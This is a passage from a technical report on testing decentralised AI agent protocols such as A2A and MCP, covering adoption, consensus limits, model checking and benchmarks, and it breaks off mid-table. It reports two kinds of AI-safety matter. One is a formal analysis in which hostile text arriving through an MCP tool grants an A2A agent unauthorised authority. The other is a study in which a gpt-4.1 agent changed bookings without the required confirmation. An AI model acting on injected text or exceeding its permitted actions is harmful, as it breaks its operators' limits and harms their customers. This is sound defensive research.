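# Testing decentralised AI agent protocols at scale

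## What decentralised agent protocols are and how widely they are used

A decentralised agent protocol is a set of rules that lets AI agents built and run by different parties find one another, exchange messages and divide work without a central controller. The most prominent protocol for messages between agents is the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and which is now a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anyone relying on such a protocol needs to establish that it still works with thousands of agents that may work against one another and come from firms that share no code. This is hard because, without a central controller, no single operator sees every message.

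### Agents, messages and who assigns the work

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions towards a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent receives a goal in words, plans subtasks, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. It also notes that small changes in the input's wording can produce entirely different outputs. This makes agents different from the programs that most network tests assume.

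A protocol defines the format, order and meaning of the messages that such programs exchange. A coordination protocol also defines how agents find one another, divide work and settle disagreements. Two agents can share a message format but have no rule for deciding which of them gets a job.

A hypothetical purchasing network has 10,000 agents, some buying and some selling, that belong to 40 firms. Under central coordination, one server would receive every request, track which suppliers are free and assign the work. A single log would hold the whole history, which makes auditing easy, but all 40 firms would have to trust the server's operator, and all work would stop whenever the server did. Under hierarchical coordination, each firm would run a dispatcher for its own agents, and a dispatcher above would deal only with those 40. Under decentralised coordination, no single party or program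 would assign the work or hold the whole state. Each buying agent would choose among the offers that reach it. Agents would have only partial knowledge, so a supplier may believe it has won a job that the buyer has already given to another supplier, with no master record to consult. Real systems mix these arrangements, and a firm may well run a strict hierarchy for its own agents while dealing with other firms as a peer.

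The purchasing network is also heterogeneous, meaning its agents differ in model, software, owner, protocol version or goal. Suppliers and buyers, for example, want opposite things on price and have no reason to reveal their limits.

Decentralised agent protocols can allocate tasks by announcement, bid and award, a method the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980 as the contract net protocol. He designed it for groups of processors that had to solve a problem jointly. A processor with a task to assign becomes the task's manager and broadcasts an announcement describing the task, who is eligible, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Other processors compare the announcements they have received and bid on those that suit them. The manager picks a winner, which may split the task and announce the parts in turn. Roles last only as long as the contract, so a processor can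 manage one task while working on another. Smith's processors shared a common purpose and could trust each other's bids.

Later work standardised the messages. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, labelled each message with a verb such as "ask" or "tell". A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), developed its successor, the Agent Communication Language, which added a formal structure with fields for sender, receiver and content, as Sander and colleagues recount. FIPA also turned the contract net into a standard sequence of messages. Programmers using either language had to agree on a vocabulary beforehand. LLMs make this less necessary because they can interpret requests that nobody foresaw. This creates a new risk, because two agents may interpret the same sentence differently.

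### One job through A2A

A2A defines four kinds of object: the agent card, the task, the message and the artifact (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*). If a furniture maker's buying agent requests a quote for 2,000 hinges from a supplier's agent, the buying agent is the client and the supplier's agent is the remote agent.

The client begins by fetching the supplier's agent card, a machine-readable file at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain. It can also take the card from a registry or from settings an engineer entered by hand. Rijo (2026) points out in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that the specification defines no standard interface for registries. That gap matters a good deal when the client and supplier are strangers, because the fixed path helps only a client that already knows the supplier's domain.

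The card gives the agent's name and provider, its skills with descriptions and sample requests, how a client can authenticate, and optional capabilities such as streaming. It also lists the agent's network addresses in order of preference. Each entry has a protocol version and one of three transports, which are ways of carrying a call over a network. The client uses the first entry it supports.

The client now authenticates and sends a message using the SendMessage operation. A message has one or more parts, each containing text, a file or structured data. Here, one part might be a sentence asking for a price and another a table of sizes. The client also sends its protocol version with the message, and a server that does not support that version returns an error.

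The supplier's agent can answer a simple question immediately. For longer work, it opens a task with its own identifier, and the task's state moves from SUBMITTED to WORKING. If the agent needs to know whether the hinges should be brass or steel, the task moves to INPUT_REQUIRED until the client answers. If credentials are missing, it moves to AUTH_REQUIRED. While the task is open, the client can hold a connection open, check the state at intervals, subscribe to a stream of updates, or provide an address for push notifications. The supplier's agent returns the quotation as an artifact, such as a document or a structured record. A task ends as COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED or REJECTED, and then accepts no further messages.

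The remote agent stays opaque throughout. The client sees the card, the task's states and whatever the supplier chooses to return, but not the model, memory, tools or plan behind them. According to Ghumare, this constraint explains the parts of A2A that look excessive. Testers outside the supplier have the same limited view, so they can confirm that a task reached COMPLETED but not whether the supplier's agent checked its stock before quoting.

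A2A handles a single delegation between two parties. None of the eleven operations in version 1.0 announces a job to many suppliers, compares their bids or prevents a buyer from placing the same order twice. The purchasing network would have to carry its announcements, bids and awards inside A2A messages and define their meaning itself. Checking that A2A is implemented correctly would therefore not test the network's rules for allocating jobs.

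### Neighbouring protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The supplier's agent might use MCP to query its stock database and A2A to deal with the buyer. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) makes the same distinction between communication with resources and collaboration among agents from different providers. According to The Information's *Panel Recap*, Google's Rao Surapaneni said MCP works well when one developer or department has full access to the data and tools, while A2A is for work that crosses from one silo to another.

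IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) competed directly with A2A for a few months. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, May 2025) compared four protocols, including ACP. ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, and IBM's BeeAI framework now includes A2A clients and servers. Test plans from early 2025 that treat ACP as a separate target are out of date.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is designed for agents that have had no previous contact. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name that leads to a public document containing the agent's cryptographic keys. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key, and the receiver checks the signature against the document. The two agents don't need accounts with each other or a shared login service, whereas an A2A client usually has to obtain a key or token before it can send anything. However,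 ANP's own type of identifier is hosted on a web domain, so whoever controls the domain controls the identity. A valid signature also proves only who holds the key, so one firm can create a thousand identifiers and appear as a thousand suppliers.

Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets agents agree on their own message formats. Two agents without a shared format start in natural language, which can express anything but requires a model call for every message. When the same kind of exchange recurs, the agents write a protocol document, a plain description of a fixed format, and identify it by a short fingerprint computed from its text. Each agent then writes a small program to handle that format, so later messages carry the fingerprint and don't need a model. According to Sander and colleagues, the motive is a trilemma: a protocol cannot be fully versatile, fully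 efficient and fully portable (easy for any new agent to adopt) at the same time. Agora balances these properties separately for each kind of conversation. This is awkward for testers because the agents invent formats after release that no test suite could have included.

Sander and colleagues examined nine actively maintained protocols and found that two negotiate formats at runtime and that decentralised discovery remains rare. Newer protocols may change this. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, already mentions a discovery protocol named ARD alongside MCP and A2A.

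### Adoption in late 2026

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding organisations. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026 and changed the message format in ways that break older parsers, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* guide explains. On 17 August, A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. By November the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate.

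It is much harder to say how many people use A2A. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the project's own notice of the move, reports more than 150 backing organisations and production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* makes similar claims. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support into their cloud platforms, so some of the backing goes beyond endorsement. But the project's notice gives no number of agents, tasks or messages, and the number of backers doesn't measure use, because an organisation can back a standard by lending its name, shipping a library or sending real orders through it.

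The picture caption in Rijo's explainer gives a much lower figure, with only 5 of 22 AI firms using A2A. The caption doesn't define "use", which could mean any of the kinds of backing just mentioned. It also doesn't name the 22 firms, so the figure can't support an adoption rate.

Anyone can look for agent cards, so outside measurements of adoption begin with them. For *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) requested the card at both its current and former paths from all 22,341 web hosts in a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces. 20,185 hosts answered, and 65 providers served a card, equal to 0.29% of the hosts in the catalogue or 0.32% of those that answered. Fifteen of the 65 cards were available only at the former path, where current clients do not look.

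Lane also graded the cards and passed only 10 of the 65, but the grades are less reliable than the counts. The checker treated a field named supportedInterfaces as an error, although version 1.0 introduced that field, according to Ghumare's guide, so a correct new card could fail while an old one passed. Some faults are real under any version, such as skills that do not form a list, which affected 12 cards.

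A later page from the same catalogue, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, counts 421 providers and grades 258 as conformant. It repeats the mistake about supportedInterfaces, and ten of the first fourteen cards on its conformant list are labelled version 0.3. The rise from 65 to 421 can be read as a growth rate only if the catalogue probed the same hosts both times. In November, Lane's *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (2026) referred to 934 conformant cards, a number subject to any errors that remain in the grading.

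A card is weak evidence that an agent does any work. Most of the companies in Lane's *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (2026) and its companion posts publish a card that comes from their documentation host and offers one generic skill. Even among the ten cards that passed in July, several led to MCP servers. Their publishers wanted a standard way to describe a service to agents and had no evident plan to exchange A2A tasks.

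Software downloads also suggest that connecting agents to tools is far more common than connecting them to one another. The personal site veda.ng reports 328 million downloads of MCP's Python package and 14 million of A2A's, a ratio of 23 to 1. The ratio is a poor measure of relative numbers of users, because automated builds inflate both totals and other companies' agent software installs MCP automatically, which raises its total further.

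Much of A2A's use is probably inside companies. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a vendor's documentation from July 2026, describes agent cards as standard inside enterprise agent platforms and still rare on the open web. This matters for testing because a single department inside a company can fix the software versions, read all the logs and switch off an agent that misbehaves, while no single party has that control over an open network of strangers.

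Online advertising comes closest to the purchasing network, because companies already use software to trade advertising space with each other. The sector has two agent protocols, AAMP and AdCP. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab summit confronts an agentic web that already arrived* reports that the AAMP registry held 10 entries in mid-March 2026, and that the five newest, including Amazon's, all used MCP. Rijo's (2026) *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* reports that Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising firm Adform, said in September that neither protocol runs at scale. He also estimated that custom integrations with the platforms that sell publishers' space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. If he is right, firms have a commercial reason to keep working on shared protocols.

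None of these figures covers networks in which thousands of agents with unrelated owners allocate work among themselves. Anyone planning such a network has little experience from live systems to draw on and must rely on tests. A test "at scale" can mean any of three things.

### More agents, more load, more variety

If every agent in the purchasing network announced one job an hour to all the others, 100 agents would send 9,900 announcements an hour and 10,000 agents would send almost 100 million, or about 28,000 a second. A hundredfold rise in agents therefore brings about a ten-thousandfold rise in messages, not counting bids. Designers avoid this by sending each announcement to a limited set of suppliers, and how that set is chosen then also needs testing.

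Load increases when the same number of agents have more work to do, because jobs arrive faster, run longer or carry bigger files. A hundred busy agents can overload a registry that could easily handle ten thousand idle ones.

More variety means more kinds of agent. If each of the 40 firms writes its own software, there are 1,560 ways to pair one firm's client with another firm's remote agent. If each firm also runs both versions 0.3 and 1.0 of A2A, there are 6,240 combinations. A trial with 10,000 copies of one program tests none of these combinations, however heavy the traffic.

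## Stating the protocol's guarantees and checking them on paper

No test can refute the claim "it scales", because it gives no quantity, limit or conditions. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes a "scalable" exchange in which agents announce jobs, bid for them and award them. The exchange was tested with a single buyer and 5, 9 and 12 bidders, which were all short Python scripts with no language model. Under the simplest acceptance rule, every bidder answered every announcement, and the average delay rose from 1–3 milliseconds with 5 bidders to 5–7 with 12. Lorenzoni and colleagues interpret the bid counts as linear scaling, but the counts grew linearly only because there was one buyer. If every agent had announced jobs at the same rate, the number of bids would have grown with the square of the number of agents.

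### Claims that can fail

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, so a single logged counterexample refutes it. The purchasing network's most important one is that no buyer confirms the same job to two suppliers. Other safety properties concern authority, and *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) expresses several of these as formulas for A2A and MCP. One requires that agent A pass to agent B only capabilities that A itself has. Another requires that no credential outlive its session.

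A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as every job ending either with a confirmed supplier or with a notice to the buyer that nobody suitable bid. A finite log cannot show that the property is false, because the outcome may still arrive after the log ends. Testers therefore add a deadline, such as two minutes, which a test can show was missed. This makes the claim stronger than the original property, which a network can satisfy while missing every deadline.

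A performance limit bounds something measurable, such as delay, messages or tokens per job. It usually applies to a stated share of jobs, so that one slow job doesn't make the claim false.

Each claim also needs an operating range, meaning the numbers of agents, loads, agent mixes and fault rates for which it is supposed to hold. *DPBench* (2026), for example, tests language-model agents that reach for shared resources at the same moment. With five agents and no communication, the share of runs that ended in deadlock (every agent waiting for another) ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Going from five agents to ten cut Gemini's rate to 10%. Adding one paragraph to the prompt, telling agents to pick up resources in a fixed order, cut it to zero. Testing only groups of ten would have missed most of the deadlocks, so a range needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

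A designer of the purchasing network might write these claims, with figures chosen here for illustration:

| Claim | Kind | Operating range | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buyer confirms one job to two suppliers | Safety | Any number of agents, any message delay, any conduct by suppliers | Two confirmations for one job in any log |
| Every job ends in a confirmation or a notice that no supplier was found | Liveness | 100 to 10,000 agents; crashed agents restart; every message arrives eventually | A loop of states, found in a model, that a job can go round for ever |
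| 99% of jobs end within two minutes | Performance | 1,000 to 10,000 agents; one job per agent per hour; no model family above 30% of agents; up to 5% of agents offline | A run inside the range in which clearly more than 1% of jobs take longer |
| No job takes more than 70 messages | Performance | As for the two-minute limit | One job that takes 71 |

The safety claim covers the widest range of conditions because a double order does as much harm in bad conditions as in good ones. The table includes no claim that the best bid wins. As *COALESCE* (2025) points out, the skills of language-model agents are often qualitative and the agents apply them with varying success, which complicates any comparison of bids. Such a claim would first need a definition of "best" that two testers would apply the same way.

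### Counting the messages

Each of the purchasing network's 40 firms runs 250 agents. The agents use five model families, with 2,000 agents on each. Every agent announces one job an hour and may bid on other agents' jobs.

Announcing every job to every agent takes almost 100 million messages an hour, and if every agent bids, the same number of bids come back. For N agents the total is close to 2N², which here is 200 million messages an hour, or about 55,600 a second. If each buyer asks only 20 candidates, the total is 2 × 20 × N, which is 400,000 an hour, or 111 a second. Awards, acceptances and confirmations add three messages per job in both designs. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) makes the same comparison for debating language models: n(n−1) messages a round when every agent messages every other, and at most nk when each agent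 hears from k peers.

The gap widens as the network grows. With 100,000 agents, announcing to everyone would take 20 billion messages an hour, while sampling would take 4 million. In the 10,000-agent network, a single supplier would receive almost three announcements a second if agents announced to everyone, but only about 20 an hour with sampling, however large the network became.

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text, which makes the difference more expensive still. Suppose a bid takes 2,000 tokens, because the supplier's model has to read the announcement, check the stock and write an offer. Announcing to everyone would then use 200 billion tokens an hour, and sampling would use 400 million. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, announcing to everyone would cost $200,000 an hour, or about $20 a job, while sampling would cost $400 an hour, or about 4 cents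 a job. At $20 a job, allocating an order for a few boxes of hinges could cost more than the seller would earn from it.

Sampling gives up some quality in return. The best supplier in the network has only a 0.2% chance of being among 20 candidates drawn at random. This hardly matters for ordinary goods, because the best of 20 random suppliers will on average be in the top 5%, but it matters a great deal for rare goods. If a share q of agents can do the job, the chance that none of the 20 can is (1−q)²⁰. That is about one in a million when half the agents can do it, 12% when a tenth can, and 82% when one in a hundred can. A buyer can keep drawing fresh samples, but for the rarest of these jobs it would need five or six rounds on average, and the two-minute limit might not leave enough time.

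Somebody also has to supply the 20 names, and A2A doesn't specify how a registry would do this. If one registry gave every buyer the same top 20, those suppliers would each receive about 10,000 announcements an hour, the same load as when everyone announces to everyone, and the other 9,980 would receive none. The network's total would still be 400,000 messages an hour, so a tester who watched only the total would miss the problem. The registry's operator would also decide who gets to trade, which is the kind of central control the design was meant to avoid.

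*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes a middle way based on gossip, in which each agent passes news on to a few peers. The agents first spread a short digest of each announcement and fetch the full text only if they want it. This would save tokens, because ordinary code could discard most digests before any model read them. It would do less to reduce the number of messages, since an announcement that reaches 9,999 agents needs at least 9,999 deliveries. The design therefore also sorts announcements by field of interest.

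All these figures are arithmetic about messages sent. They don't show whether the machines can keep up, or whether throughput falls as agents join.

### Limits on agreement

When messages can be late, the safety and liveness claims in the table conflict. Suppose a buyer awards a job to supplier A and hears nothing back. If the buyer waits and A has crashed, the job never ends. If the buyer gives the job to supplier B and A's acceptance was just slow, both suppliers may start work. A confirmation message prevents this duplication if suppliers wait for it before starting and the buyer keeps a record so that it never confirms a job twice. But the confirmed supplier can still crash before it starts, and the buyer cannot tell a crashed supplier from a slow one.

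In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no design removes this difficulty altogether. They assumed a network that delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but with no limit on how long delivery takes. The processes have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use time-outs, and they can't detect that another process has stopped. Under these conditions, every deterministic protocol that never reaches conflicting decisions has some possible run in which it never decides, even if at most one process may stop.

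The proof is about processes that each start with 0 or 1 and must settle on a common value. A state is open if either value is still possible. At least one starting state must be open. Otherwise, in a sequence of starting states where neighbours differ in only one process's input, a state that always leads to 0 would be next to one that always leads to 1. If the process whose input differs stays silent, the others can run identically from both states and must reach the same decision, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open state, the network can deliver any waiting message, after a suitable series of other steps, and still leave the outcome open. Repeating this gives a run in which every message arrives and no process crashes, but no decision is ever made. The protocol fails even without a crash because it must allow for one.

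Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions about timing and for weaker requirements, such as termination with probability 1, rather than concluding that agreement is hopeless in practice. Widely used agreement protocols such as Paxos and Raft treat time-outs as guesses about which nodes have failed, and are designed so that a wrong guess can cause delay but not inconsistency. Safety therefore always holds, and liveness holds while the network delivers messages reasonably promptly. This is why the two claims in the table have different operating ranges.

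The purchasing network can also reduce how much agreement it needs. Each buyer alone decides who gets its job, so a durable record on the buyer's machine is enough to prevent double confirmations. The firms need to agree only on shared facts, such as whether a supplier has been expelled.

Agreement is harder when some participants lie. A Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily, for instance by telling one firm that a supplier has been expelled and another that it has not. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980 that a group needs at least 3f+1 participants to tolerate f Byzantine agents. In a network with unpredictable delays, a group of n must act on n−f replies, because the f Byzantine agents may never answer. But the missing f may be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies received could be lies. The n−2f honest replies must outnumber those f, so n must be greater than 3f. Four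 participants can tolerate one liar, and 40 can tolerate 13. Smaller groups suffice if messages carry unforgeable signatures and the network has a known limit on delay.

The bound assumes that we can count independent participants. If each agent counts as one participant, a network of 10,000 can tolerate 3,333 liars, but 14 colluding firms would control 3,500 agents. Since one firm can create as many identifiers as it likes, the network should give each firm one vote. Even then, firms that use the same model may make the same mistakes. A flaw shared by two model families would affect 4,000 agents.

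A group of 10,000 is also too large to vote on every dispute, but a small committee drawn at random may include too many Byzantine members. A committee of 20 tolerates six. If 10% of all agents are Byzantine, about 0.24% of such committees will have seven or more. At 10,000 jobs an hour, with a committee for every job, that would be about 24 bad committees an hour. A committee of 100 tolerates 33 Byzantine members, and the chance of drawing more than that is below one in a billion.

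*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) raises another difficulty: the number of compromised agents can grow during operation as one infects the next, so it may come to exceed a fixed f. The classical guarantees can still apply to language-model agents, because they put no restriction on faulty participants and require an honest one only to follow the voting rules, which ordinary code can do once a model has supplied the vote. The survey therefore goes too far in concluding that random outputs and opaque reasoning rule these guarantees out. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) supports this reading. Agents that ran the agreement from a prompt could fail to agree even when the group met the 3f+1 condition, and wrapping them in a classical filtering algorithm restored agreement where every agent could reach every other.

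### Model checking

Model checking can often tell a designer whether a particular protocol has a mistake, which general theorems don't. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla proposed it in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* as a practical alternative to proofs by hand. The designer describes the starting state, the steps that participants may take, and the property that should hold. A program then works through every state that any order of steps can reach. If the property fails somewhere, the program prints the steps that lead there.

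TLA+ is a widely used language for such descriptions, and it has a checker called TLC. A first model of the purchasing network might have one buyer, two suppliers and one job, with steps for announcing, bidding, awarding, accepting, timing out and crashing. If the designer had left out the confirmation message, TLC would return a short trace in which the buyer awards the job to A, times out and awards it to B, and then both suppliers start work. A live test might run for weeks before a message was late at the point that causes this failure, but TLC checks every order of steps the model allows.

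Clarke and colleagues showed that the work grows only in proportion to the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If a supplier can be in four conditions with respect to one job (not asked, asked, has bid, holds the award), then three suppliers have 64 combinations, ten have over a million, and 10,000 have a number with 6,021 digits. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) used TLC on coordination protocols for groups of three to seven language-model agents. For one standard puzzle about sharing resources, the number of states rose from 336 with three agents to 867,000 with seven, roughly a sevenfold increase per agent. At that rate, 20 agents would have about 10¹⁷ states. All 48 tasks in the paper finished in under a minute, but with far fewer than 10,000 agents.

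A better checker can't close the gap in general either. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no procedure can take an arbitrary protocol and decide whether a property holds for every number of participants (Apt recalls the paper in *Two three pages papers*, 2012). N simple processes can together imitate a computer with N cells of memory, so one can build a protocol that misbehaves at some N exactly when a given program eventually halts. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. A particular protocol may still have a proof, but designers can't count on a tool to find it, and a clean check with five agents doesn't by itself guarantee that the property holds for six.

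### How small models found the errors in Chord

Small models can still reveal a lot, as the history of Chord shows. Chord is a peer-to-peer protocol, published in 2001, that arranges computers in a ring so that any of them can find data held by any other. Each computer keeps a short list of those that follow it in the ring, and repairs the list as others join, leave or fail. The original papers listed "provable correctness" among Chord's distinguishing features. For several years the 2001 paper was among the most cited in computer science, and programmers implemented Chord many times.

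Pamela Zave of AT&T wrote a small model of Chord in a language called Alloy and checked it automatically. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) reports that the protocol did not guarantee that members could always find each other again after failures. A companion paper had claimed that seven properties always hold, but each of them can fail.

One flaw she reported later can occur with only three computers. The original Chord starts with a single member, say number 48. Members 62 and 37 join, and each fills both places in its list with 48, the only other member it knows. If 48 then fails, 62 and 37 cannot find each other. A simulation that began with a thousand members would never pass through this state.

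Zave's corrected version starts with at least r+1 members, where r is the length of the lists, so the network has a minimum size that the original designers had missed. She proved the new version correct by hand for networks of any size, and used Alloy to check the argument for lists of up to three entries and networks of up to nine nodes. With lists of two entries, increasing the model from five nodes to six exposed many new errors in her drafts, so a designer who had stopped at five would have approved a faulty draft. Going beyond six exposed no new errors, which is encouraging, but six nodes may not be enough for other protocols.

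Critics replied that the flaws were obvious and every implementer had fixed them, or that they were too unlikely to matter. Zave answered that some published code still contained them, that users had reported unreliable implementations, and that failures in distributed systems are so hard to diagnose that nobody could know the flaws were harmless. Her earlier paper, *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015), reports that it was not difficult to model the original and check its claims, but that it was difficult to repair the design and prove the repair correct.

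The corrected proof assumes reliable communication, no malicious members, and time-outs that never mistake a slow member for a dead one. Fischer and colleagues did not assume that members could tell the two apart.

The hard part of a general proof is finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and survives every step. Zave describes a long, difficult search for hers. *It Takes a Village* (2025) notes that her invariant doesn't resemble any of the properties the original papers had claimed. AI agents now take on this kind of search. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), agents write proofs about TLA+ specifications of real systems, first testing candidate invariants on small models. A separate proof checker then verifies the general argument. If such agents become dependable, designers will have less reason to stop at small models.

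### Formal analyses of A2A and MCP

*Systematization of Knowledge* (December 2025), a review of MCP's security, still described formal verification of the protocol as largely an open problem. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues have since modelled MCP, A2A, ANP and two protocols that share the abbreviation ACP in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026). They collected each specification's clauses on what participants must, should or may do, translated them into TLA+, and checked up to eleven security properties per protocol. Where the model checker TLC found a violation, they tried to reproduce it in the protocol's own software libraries. Of 55 combinations of protocol and property, 35 failed, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or were not checked.

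A2A passed the checks on message format, task lifecycle and identity. It failed those on delegation, consent, audit records and the withdrawal of credentials, and the library reproduced all four failures. In the delegation trace, one agent grants another a capability, and a hostile step then passes on more authority than the grant contained. Zheng and colleagues call this a design gap rather than a violation, because the A2A specification has no rule about how much authority an agent may pass on. In the purchasing network, a buying agent with a $500 spending limit could therefore give a subcontractor a higher limit without breaking A2A, so the firms would have to write the missing rule themselves.

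Combining protocols caused further failures. Zheng and colleagues modelled eight pairings and found violations of 30 out of 43 properties. In the pairing of MCP with A2A, hostile text arrives through an MCP tool, the software connecting the two protocols passes it on, and an agent on the A2A side ends up with more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol assigns responsibility for that software. Any supplier's agent that looks up its stock through MCP and answers buyers through A2A includes software of this kind.

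The A2A model had four agents, three capabilities and eight messages, and TLC explored at most 12 operations. A violation at that size is conclusive because a larger network contains the small one, but a pass covers only that size. Zheng and colleagues warn against reading their results as proofs for unbounded systems. They ran the A2A tests on library version 0.3.25, so anyone relying on version 1.0 should repeat them. None of the eleven properties concerns job allocation, so the claim that no buyer confirms a job twice needs its own model.

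### Proofs when a language model makes the choice

These formal models leave out the LLM. Zheng and colleagues represent the effects of text and authority but not what happens inside an LLM. *μACP* (2026) verified a small message language for agents, checking the message headers and resource counters but not the content. Such a proof is still useful if it holds whatever the LLM does.

Xia and colleagues achieve this by writing each decision as a branch. Where an agent may approve a document or ask for changes, TLC follows both paths, even if the agent would hardly ever take one of them. In the purchasing network, the branch would be "pick any one of the 20 bidders, or none", and a proof that no job gets two confirmations would hold for every pick, however poor. The branches have no probabilities, so the check can show that a deadlock is possible but not how often it would occur.

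The proof covers only the choices on the list. Xia and colleagues put the verified steps into each agent's prompt and added a monitor that blocked messages on undeclared channels but did not enforce the order of steps. In a paired comparison on 15 tasks, 14.1% of runs with verified protocols got stuck, either in deadlock or in endless fruitless activity, compared with 31.1% of runs with unverified ones. Some verified runs still got stuck because agents could depart from the order that TLC had checked. Over all 48 tasks, 4.5% of runs got stuck when a mediator carried out every coordination step for the agents, compared with 8.8% under the monitor. But the mediator couldn't adapt when a tool failed, so only 44.7% of its runs met every objective, compared with 81.5% under the monitor.

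Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, prevent deadlock by construction. A developer writes one workflow for all the participants, and a tool derives each participant's program from it, adding messages to notify the others which branch an agent has taken. The proof assistant Lean has checked that the derived programs cannot deadlock, whatever the language models answer. The proof does not cover whether answers are correct or tasks succeed. It also does not cover agents that run other programs, so the method suits one firm's own agents better than 40 firms that share no code.

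A firm can also enforce rules on its own agent one step at a time. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested this in simulated airline customer service, where the agent needs an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. Simulated customers pushed back with remarks like "just do it and stop asking". With the rule only in its prompt, an agent based on gpt-4.1 made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks. When the software withheld the booking tools until the customer had said yes, the agent made no unconfirmed changes, and its success rate did not differ significantly. Sikaroudi points out that this result depends on how confirmation is defined. The software looked for the word "yes", and would have accepted "yes, but not that one".

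For the purchasing network, this suggests putting the confirmation step in ordinary code. The model reads the bids and returns one supplier's identifier, and the code checks the buyer's record and sends a single confirmation. Other firms' agents are beyond the buyer's control, so the designer should model them as able to send any message at any time, and try to prove only what holds regardless of what they send. Checks on live traffic can cover part of the rest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software for A2A that tests each message against fixed rules as it arrives. This takes far less computation than exploring every state, but covers only the messages that agents send. Neither method can establish that a supplier's model will read "brass" and quote for brass, or that 99% of jobs will end within two minutes, so those claims need measurements.

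## Measuring protocols in controlled benchmarks

A controlled benchmark runs the same work over two or more protocols and keeps everything else the same, so that any difference in the results comes from the protocol. Published benchmarks mostly cover groups of 2 to 100 agents, since larger populations usually require simulation. Several of these benchmarks changed other things along with the protocol.

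### Changing only the communication layer

The model, prompts, tools, workload and amount of compute can all change a result, as can the protocol. To compare two ways of announcing jobs in the purchasing network, a tester could take 1,000 recorded jobs with known stock and prices, give every supplier's agent the same model version and instructions, and change only the code that sends and receives messages. Alternating between the two versions keeps a temporary slowdown at the model provider from affecting only one of them. The tester can also measure the overhead of using any protocol by running a third version in which the agents call one another as ordinary functions inside a single program.

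Compute is the hardest of these to hold fixed because there are two reasonable ways to do it. The tester can give every agent the same budget, so a bigger group uses more compute in total, or give every group the same total, so each agent in a bigger group gets less. Equal budgets per agent suit the purchasing network, where each firm pays for its own agents. A fixed total suits a firm deciding whether to split a job among several of its own agents.

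The tester also has to decide where the protocol ends. Code that resends a lost message or reconnects after a crash may belong to the protocol, to its software library or to the application. Switching this code off makes the comparison cleaner but removes behaviour that real users would get.

*Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compares MCP with A2A in an application that answers questions about open-source projects. Each of the three versions of the application (MCP, A2A, and a hybrid that chose between them) answered the same 30 queries five times, for 450 runs in all. Every run used Claude Sonnet 4. On simple queries, the MCP version took 8.9 seconds and the A2A version 19.8. On complex ones, A2A was faster (45.1 seconds against 51.8) and cheaper (7.9 cents against 13.0), because it used 11,318 tokens per query instead of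 34,959.

The MCP version was a single agent with four tools, and the A2A version was a coordinator with four specialist agents. The single agent collected every tool's output in one growing history, while each specialist kept its own short history. Five agents that called each other as ordinary functions would probably save about as many tokens without A2A. The experiment therefore compared one agent with five, so its results can't be credited to either protocol.

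### Four protocols on one server

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to changing only the protocol. The team wrote each workflow once and ran it over A2A, ACP, ANP and Agora on a single server, with one open-weight model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) on its least random setting. The four scenarios were questions about documents, a steady stream of short questions, agent crashes and security probes. The tests used version 0.3.3 of A2A's library, which predates the new message format of version 1.0. ACP has since merged into A2A.

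In the streaming scenario, a coordinator and four workers process 1,000 questions, and each worker takes a new question from a shared queue when it finishes the last. The times per question, in seconds, were:

| Protocol | Mean | 95% confidence interval | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
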